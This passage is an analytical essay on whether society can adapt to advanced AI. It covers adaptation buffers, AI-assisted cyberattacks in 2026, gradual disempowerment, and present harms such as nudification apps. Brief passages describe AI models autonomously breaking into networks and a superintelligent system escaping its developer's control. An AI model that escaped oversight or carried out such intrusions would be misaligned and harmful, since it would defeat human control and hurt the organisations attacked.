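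Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because AI gets harder to restrict as it gets cheaper, which is also why a fixed cap on computing power eventually fails. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions also block good uses. For example, removing virology from a model's training so that it can't help terrorists also prevents it from helping medical students with the subject.

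Society has usually adapted slowly. It took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes existing preparations for AI as "uneven and largely untested". Whether society can absorb AGI therefore depends a great deal on how much warning people get.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains where that warning could come from. She distinguishes controls on the most advanced models of the day from controls on a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, so few companies can build them. But once a model has reached a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium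 needed for a nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner concludes that nobody can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation indefinitely, but that society can use the time before it spreads. Toner calls the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

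Suppose the gap is nine months. If people start at once, a defence that takes six months to put in place will be ready three months early, and one that takes eighteen months will be nine months late. To have the slower defence ready in time, people would have to start nine months before the ability existed. Time spent deciding also counts, so if a government takes four months to approve the six-month defence, it will be a month late.

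Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping their best models private for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting abilities earlier, for example by testing how much a model helps novices make biological weapons. Slowing the whole industry would also help, since a six-month gap would become twelve months at half the speed. But if only the leaders slowed down, their followers would catch up sooner and the buffer would shrink.

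Researchers usually measure the buffer by comparing the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar gap using a different index. The gap in general ability may be smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

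Newer tests suggest the gap for hacking has held roughly steady. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested both models on three simulated networks. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi's files about five months later, in November. With a gap of four to seven months, the six-month defence in the example would arrive between two months late and one month early, even if work on it started immediately.

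### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have much longer than that to adapt to most of AI's effects. They divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship. Building a better language model is an invention, turning it into a legal research tool is an innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that most advances in generative AI had been inventions and that widespread diffusion was still far off.

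They expect diffusion to be slow because organisations have to change how they work, meet safety requirements and learn what a system can be trusted with. A model may pass a medical exam years before a hospital reorganises around it. In his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will unfold "Over decades" and advises policymakers to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

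Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to prevention partly because prevention takes so much effort. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay they also ran in their newsletter, notes that limiting nuclear weapons took an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on materials that are hard to make, such as enriched uranium. Copying a finished AI model needs nothing comparable, though training a new frontier model does. Keeping AI in few hands also concentrates power and creates single points of failure, according to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*. For example, one theft can undo safety measures that depend on nobody else having a model.

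*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* later clarified the original paper's position. It says institutions will have to react quickly to effects nobody can foresee, and that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as possible catastrophes. It also says "AI as Technology" would have been a better title for the original paper in an ideal world, because some readers took "normal" to mean that adapting would be easy.

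Progress in 2026 has damaged some parts of this view more than others. Its forecast is about how fast people put AI to use, so the year's mathematical proofs don't refute it, and one year can't settle a prediction about decades. Events inside the AI companies are harder to reconcile with it. If METR's guess is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, at least one organisation has reorganised its most important work around AI very quickly. An AI company can do this because it understands its own models and needs no outside approval to use them.

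Criminals don't need approval either.

### Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. For a while, defenders seemed to be ahead. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September software makers had issued fixes at record rates and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November Richard Horne, who runs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The programmers who maintain Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. But Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented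 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later, NCSC officials said they had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that directs an AI model through an attack step by step. Security testers had originally written it to probe their clients' defences. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the hacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and within 90 minutes it had done so through a long-familiar type of flaw. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike described the case to a conference.

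None of the weaknesses were new, and the NCSC officials wrote that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacks were also easy to detect because they generated so much traffic, although the officials warned that future tools might be stealthier. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since ordinary defences still work against a technology that mostly makes old attacks faster and cheaper. However, the officials were judging what would have worked and didn't count the attacks that failed.

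Attackers acted before the buffer ran out. Some used open-weight models, while others avoided any wait by buying illegally resold access to closed ones. Toner had warned that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and this seems to have happened. The CrowdStrike analyst said that even older models such as DeepSeek's were effective with good enough software around them. Defenders therefore have less time than the gap between open and closed models suggests.

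Japan has the most detailed public figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within days of discovering them, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives the number of reports of leaks caused by unauthorised access. The daily averages are its totals divided by the number of days.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
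| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1–16 | 830 | 51.9 |

In those six and a half months, companies filed 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year. The cumulative number of people affected by the leaks was about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people were affected more than once. The true total could be larger because the figures exclude banks and telecommunications firms, as Xinhua noted in *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

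The Japanese figures are better evidence about breaches than about AI. The commission doesn't mention AI in its summary, although *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. A company and its contractor may both report the same incident, so the number of attacks probably rose less than the reports did.

A company that secures its own computers perfectly can still lose its customers' data if a supplier's computers are not secure. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that 52 of the 237 breaches MM Research Institute counted in November came through providers of cloud services such as email distribution, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. An attack on one provider on November 13 led to breaches at about 2,200 companies.

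Help was also scarce. Reuters surveyed 16 security companies and found breaches had risen by 30% to 100%, as Kobie reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026). Some admitted they lacked the staff to take on everyone who asked, though not all agreed that the industry was struggling. Relying on experts to clean up after an attack works less well when thousands of organisations need them in the same month.

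Fixing a flaw protects only the people who install the fix, and installing fixes in a hurry can cause new problems. Johnson mentions outages in the United States that seemed to result partly from widespread patching. This may partly explain why attackers have gained more from AI so far. David Chismon of the NCSC thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defences aren't reliable enough. An attacker can just try again when their AI makes a mistake, but the same kind of mistake by a defender's AI may shut down a hospital's computers.

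### A warning about better-defended networks

Ordinary defences may soon not be enough. On December 1 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. With their safeguards against hacking switched off, both models broke in on every completed run. Until April, no publicly released model had completed the institute's earlier test, which had much weaker defences.

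KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168. The institute had spent five months building the network, and the models beat it the first time it was used. But nobody was defending the network during the test, it was smaller than most company networks, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than the testers had intended. The NCSC said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it thought the latest models could "possibly – perhaps likely" compromise some British companies. It now wants organisations to install urgent fixes within hours instead of days.

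The NCSC expects open-weight models to match this ability during 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would end between January and April 2027. More than two months of that gap had passed before the public learned of the test. Companies could use the remaining time to strengthen their passwords and disconnect unnecessary systems, but few could replace all their old equipment.

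Narayanan's slides describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track". Events in the autumn of 2026 make that look too optimistic for computer security. Most of the necessary defences existed, but many organisations had put off using them for years and then had only months to catch up.

### Harms that come too fast or can't be undone

Adaptation relies on learning from mistakes, so it works best when the first mistakes are survivable. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can make a stolen medical history private again or recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some risks could cause permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to remedy it.

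Toner explicitly leaves the risk of an AI takeover out of the argument for adaptation buffers. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer is also less relevant to this risk. If the first superintelligent system escapes its developer's control, the danger begins with that system, however long other developers would have taken to build a copy.

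Adaptation can fail when harms arrive too quickly, even if each one is manageable. Suppose a government needs a year to defend against each new threat and can work on two at once. It can then keep up with one new threat every six months. If a threat arrives every four months, the government finishes its defence against the first one 12 months after it appears, against the fifth after 20 months, and against the ninth after 28. These numbers are invented, but institutions that coped well at first could fall steadily further behind in the same way, without getting any worse at their work.

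Toner shares this concern and wouldn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and the risk of losing control of AI.

### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control of society without any attack or sudden failure. Bernardi and colleagues describe how this might begin. An AI system seems to make better decisions than a manager, so a company lets it make more decisions, and a competitor does the same. Government departments and armies follow. As the decisions become harder for humans to check, institutions start using AI to audit AI. Nobody intends any harm, and each step may look sensible on its own.

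Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over those roles, these institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of their power to make the institutions serve them. The losses could reinforce one another. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and those companies have more money to influence the state.

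Adapting to AI in the ordinary sense can make this problem worse, which makes it awkward for absorption. A ministry that hands decisions to AI to keep up with events is adapting, and so is a newspaper that replaces its writers with AI to survive. The danger also has no arrival date, so there is no buffer in which to prepare for it.

People might keep their political influence even if their work were no longer needed. Pensioners are a partial precedent, since they do no paid work and politicians still compete for their votes. But they live in countries that need millions of other people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody. Elections would still give citizens a formal way to resist losing influence, provided they noticed the loss while officials still needed their cooperation.

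Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion is a stronger reply. If AI takes decades to spread through institutions, voters have time to decide which roles to keep for humans, and people can supervise AI in many of the others. This reply holds only if people can still understand what they are supervising. A manager who approves a thousand AI decisions a day without being able to judge them satisfies a rule about human oversight but has very little influence over those decisions.

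### How much restraint absorption needs

Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, and they recommend that companies release frontier models in stages to give society more time. Toner also values the current practice of keeping frontier models private for months before anyone publishes an equivalent. If the leading companies instead published their models' files as soon as they finished training them, there would be no buffer, and any defence that people had not already prepared would be late.

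Many adaptive measures restrict how AI is used. In 2023 US senators proposed a law to keep humans in control of any decision to launch nuclear weapons. It would leave companies free to build AGI but require the armed forces to give up a possible advantage in speed. Measures against gradual disempowerment would require many more institutions to give up possible advantages, and would have to stay in place even when a rival without them was doing better. Governments would face a milder version of the competition that makes it hard to slow AI development.

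Adapting to AGI without restraining it at all is not a serious option for its most dangerous abilities, and the best-known advocates of adaptation don't propose it. For fraud and most hacking, a little restraint and a lot of ordinary preparation might be enough. For a system that could escape human control, people would have to finish adapting before it existed. If they started too late, someone would have to delay the system.

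Someone who believes AGI is inevitable can accept these restraints, just as they can accept pacing, and even small ones could make a difference. If developers waited three more months before publishing the weights of models that are good at hacking, today's gap of four to seven months would become seven to ten, and a defence that takes six months would be ready in time if people started on it immediately. But Moonshot AI and other open-weight developers would have to agree to wait, and the closed companies would have to stop criminals from reselling access to their models in the meantime.

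## The case for dealing with present harms first

Strong passwords and prompt software updates protect people whether or not AGI ever arrives. Some people think most work on the harms AI causes now would also help either way, and that governments should do that work first. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The harms are certain, because they are already happening.
2. The victims are identifiable.
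3. People know remedies that work.
4. People can check the results and correct their mistakes.
5. So effort spent on present harms reliably does good, and it should come first.

If the premises are true, they show that the effort does good. Showing that it should come first also requires comparing it with other uses of the same time and money, including work on AGI.

### The main advocates

The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies AI's effects on society, argued in 2025 that people who live and work with AI should count as experts on it. Its examples include nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI and parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms. The institute thinks talk of AGI gives engineers authority in fields they don't know well and makes workers seem like "collateral damage" of a great transformation instead of participants in it. On this view, dealing with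 present harms also changes who decides what counts as a problem, because a nurse can tell whether a monitoring system misses sick patients, while nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence.

In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna named wrongful arrests, growing surveillance and deepfake pornography as existing dangers. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* advises people to ask how a system was evaluated, who benefits from it, who is harmed and what those people can do about it. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bender lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Ball quotes her in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and objects that journalists mostly assumed the people building AI must know best.

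In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) argues that existential risk deserves some attention but that society has "proven methods to address disruptive technology" and should use them. He says harm often comes from people overrating AI. According to Grossman, the US military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets in Iran and bombed an elementary school as a result, killing more than 100 children. He also mentions an allegation that the insurer UnitedHealth used a model with a very high error rate to deny claims. If he is right about these cases, AI can do terrible damage long before it is generally intelligent, because people trust it with decisions it makes badly.

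### Doubts about AGI itself

Hanna and Bender call AGI a myth. AI Now has similar doubts, citing a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also cites scholars who say that AI can only rearrange what people have already created. The survey is old for this field, and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations makes the scholars' claim harder to defend because it settled an open mathematical question.

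The case for dealing with present harms first doesn't depend on any of these doubts. None of its four premises mentions AGI, and someone who expects AGI in 2028 can still want nudification apps off the market today. But disbelief in AGI makes the conclusion easier to reach, because a disbeliever doesn't have to weigh present harms against a danger from AGI. An advocate who relies on that disbelief has a weaker case each time AI improves. Such improvements weaken Grossman's case less, because he allows that existential risk deserves some attention.

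### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude or sexual image of the person in it. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that up to 95% of deepfakes online are pornographic images made without consent, and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women. Before the EU ban, victims had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said the EU was now "stopping it at source".

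Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has forbidden companies to offer AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. Users break the ban only if they use a system to make such images. National authorities are the main enforcers, and companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their annual turnover.

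On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In October the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main precaution seemed to be asking users to confirm, by ticking a box or dismissing a warning, that the person in the photo had consented.

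Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of a person who didn't exist. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects identifiable people. To find out whether a site would refuse a photo of a real person, an inspector would have to upload one. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photos or create a legally protected way to test them with images that volunteers donate.

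The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of AI nudification tools, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one leading site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

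One day is too short to judge a ban, though the sites had more than four months' notice. Regulators also have other ways to reach them. Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google to operate, and that Meta had carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. The models will be harder to deal with. At least two sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and people who can run such a model at home don't need a website. The ban could still prevent a lot of harm, because most people who would upload a photo to a website won't run a model at home.

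### The duties the EU postponed

The law that banned nudification apps also postponed much of the EU's AI Act. According to the National Law Review, companies were due to meet the Act's requirements for many "high-risk" systems on August 2, 2026. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The new deadline is December 2, 2027 for these systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, machinery and toys.

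Officials gave several reasons, none of which concerned AGI. According to the law's preamble, complying had become a heavier burden than expected because the technical standards showing companies how to do it and the national arrangements for checking it were both late. Members of the European Parliament wanted fixed dates for "predictability and legal certainty", according to the Parliament's March press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) describes the change as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive.

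Digital rights groups objected. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) calls the law a rollback of safeguards "before they even apply". ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that companies will probably rush noncompliant systems to market before the new date.

The official reasons have some merit, since a company can't easily follow an unfinished standard. But the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and two years later its institutions still weren't ready to enforce these requirements. Nudification apps were probably also easier to ban because few respectable businesses depend on them, whereas many employers and banks use the systems whose rules the EU postponed.

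### Companion chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. More families later sued, claiming their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

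In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. Within about 15 months of Garcia's lawsuit, the families had obtained some compensation and the company had changed its product, which is quick compared with most regulation.

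Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It owed more than $50 million, and Disney made an opening bid of $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. They wrote that the company had marketed its chatbots as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

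The company blamed its bankruptcy on its costs as well as its legal troubles, and the lawsuits may not take a dangerous product off the market. The company planned to auction its assets, so a buyer could keep the chatbots running for their more than 20 million monthly users. Bankruptcy can also reduce compensation. Disney's opening bid was less than half of what the company owed, so unless someone offered much more, a family with an unpaid claim might recover only part of it.

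Nobody has published a reliable count of the children these chatbots have harmed, or good evidence that the age limit helped. Some teenagers probably lie about their age or switch to another chatbot. To find out whether the limit helped, researchers would need to know how often minors discussed self-harm on the platform before and after November 2025, and what those who left did instead.

### Entry-level jobs

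The evidence that AI is taking jobs from young people is much more disputed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, and the paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

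Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10), up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

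Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. They say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version that put the gap at 16%, agreed that young workers in these fields were struggling but thought the explanation was flawed. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain.

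Some of the evidence points to AI. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. A generally weak economy doesn't easily explain the pattern either, because it should also have hurt young people in less exposed occupations, whose employment grew.

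Other researchers, using different data and methods, have reached a range of results. The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees and a larger share of AI-exposed occupations than the economy as a whole, so the 19% figure may not apply to all young Americans. Studies can also disagree because they measure different things, such as hiring and headcount. Hiring can fall while headcount stays the same if fewer people leave.

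The right remedy depends on the cause. If AI now does junior work more cheaply, governments could pay employers to train beginners, since firms will eventually need experienced staff. If the cause is a weak economy, the same subsidy might mostly go to firms that would soon have hired those people anyway. So far, the main result is better measurement. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the Stanford team promises to update its key figures every month.

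### How well the premises hold up

| | Nudification apps | Companion chatbots and minors | Entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the harm certain? | Yes | Serious in some cases, but its full extent is unknown | The American gap is real, but its cause is disputed |
| Are the victims identifiable? | Often, once somebody finds an image | The families who sued are, but others may not be | Only as a group |
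| Is a remedy known? | A ban, though enforcement has barely begun | Liability and age limits, with little evidence of how well they work | No |
| Can people check the results? | Partly, by counting visits to websites | Only with the companies' data | Yes, though not easily the effect of AI |

Being certain that a harm exists doesn't show how large it is. A programme with a 10% chance of protecting a million people would protect 100,000 on average, which is more than a programme certain to protect 1,000 people from the same harm. The first premise is therefore a reason for people to be confident that they are working on a real problem, but not that it is the biggest one.

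Advocates can reply that repeated small harms add up, as in Jonathan Glover's example of bandits who do just as much harm by stealing one bean at a time. If one in a hundred of October's 6.3 million EU visits produced an image of a real person who hadn't consented, the sites would make 63,000 such images a month, or about 756,000 a year. The one-in-a-hundred share is invented, but the total would be large even if the share were much smaller.

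Small harms can also accumulate in one person's life. Suppose someone applies to 20 employers, each with an 80% chance of rejecting them. If the employers decide independently, the applicant has about a 99% chance of getting at least one offer. If they all use the same software and get the same answer from it, the chance is only 20%. A mistake that would be a minor setback at one firm could then keep someone out of work.

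This reply works well, but it makes the argument depend on how large the sum of small harms is. Advocates need to estimate that sum before they can compare it with anything else, and they can seldom do so accurately for AI because victims often don't know that a system harmed them.

The main problem with the premise that victims are identifiable is that some victims may never learn what harmed them. A person who finds a fake nude image of herself knows that somebody has harmed her, but an applicant rejected by biased software may never learn that software was involved. The EU has postponed requirements to keep records and, in many cases, to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, so the delay will make victims harder to find. Being identifiable also doesn't make a victim matter more. People tend to give more generously to a child with a name and a photograph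 than to thousands of unnamed children, who need help just as much. But identifying a victim does provide someone who can testify, receive compensation and report whether a remedy worked.

Grossman's phrase "proven methods" is too strong for these cases. Governments have long experience with product liability, safety testing and bans, so they know what kinds of remedies to try. They know much less about which ones work on AI, and the EU's late standards show that a law can pass well before companies can follow it and officials can enforce it.

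The strongest part of the case is that mistakes can be corrected, which matters most when nobody is sure a remedy will work. The EU can use the October figures as a baseline for judging its ban. If visits to nudification sites haven't fallen by next summer, regulators could put pressure on the companies that host and advertise the sites. If people have moved to new sites, researchers can count those visits too.

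## Whether debate about AGI distracts from present harms

Researchers can count visits to nudification sites to see whether the EU's ban is working. The distraction argument is much harder to test because it concerns work that doesn't get done, such as a workplace surveillance bill that legislators never draft because they spend the session debating superintelligence.

People who say that debate about AGI distracts from present harms usually make three claims: that talk of AGI and extinction draws public attention away from those harms, that it draws away money and lawmakers' time, and that companies use it to avoid regulation. Any of these could be true without the others. The public could stay worried about fraud while lawmakers neglected it, and a company could try to avoid regulation by talking about extinction and fail. The claims also need different evidence: surveys and counts of news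 stories for public attention, budgets and bills for money and lawmakers' time, and lobbying records for what companies want.

### How critics put the argument

The argument became prominent with the replies to the 2023 pause letter. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) were among the first to reply, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic Parrots" is the nickname of their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. This is slightly unfair, because marking synthetic media would address one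 of those harms. But few people remember the letter for that recommendation, and their main complaint was about emphasis.

That June, Nature's editors told readers in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They made all three claims, comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention from the real issues and writing that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

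The philosopher Huw Price, a former director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought the editorial reckless. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His rough standard is commercial aviation, which has perhaps three serious accidents a year in about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in ten million flights. Nobody at Nature could have known that the risk from AI was that low. Price's argument is a good answer to people who dismiss the risk, but it doesn't show that attention to the risk, even if justified, takes nothing from other problems.

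Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, objects only to how much attention a possible AI apocalypse gets. He told Axios in November 2026 that people obviously should worry about one, but that the focus on it was "stealing all the attention" (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He would like more discussion of how to get employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, what AI is doing to schools, and what it could do for health care.

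The science writer Philip Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, citing a suggestion by Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, that warnings of extinction may create a convenient smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball thinks that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were both sincere. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at 10% or more. The policy writer Geoff Mulgan, by contrast, believes that the industry distracts people on purpose.

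### Which premise is weakest

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstructed a two-premise version of the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies frame those debates around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
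2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts people from the harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, debate about AGI does distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would reduce work on present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of AGI, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, but tobacco and energy executives also had great influence, and they usually played down the dangers of their products. Companies also respond to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable",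 and Google took the feature offline. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The last example proves less than Swoboda and colleagues think. By the time Newsom vetoed the bill, California's legislators had already spent time debating and passing it. It is also relevant that Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about losing control of AI may think that would achieve little.

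The second premise is weaker, because it can fail even if all four effects are real. It assumes, without saying so, that the attention, money or time would otherwise have gone to present harms. An investor who didn't buy shares in an AI company would probably buy shares in something else rather than fund a campaign against facial recognition. A senator who skipped a hearing on superintelligence might spend the afternoon on farm subsidies. The assumption is most plausible for the fourth effect, since a legislature has limited days and the same few members and staff often handle everything to do with AI.

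### What happens when people read about extinction

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

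Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with a short opening text. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

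Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines.

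| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
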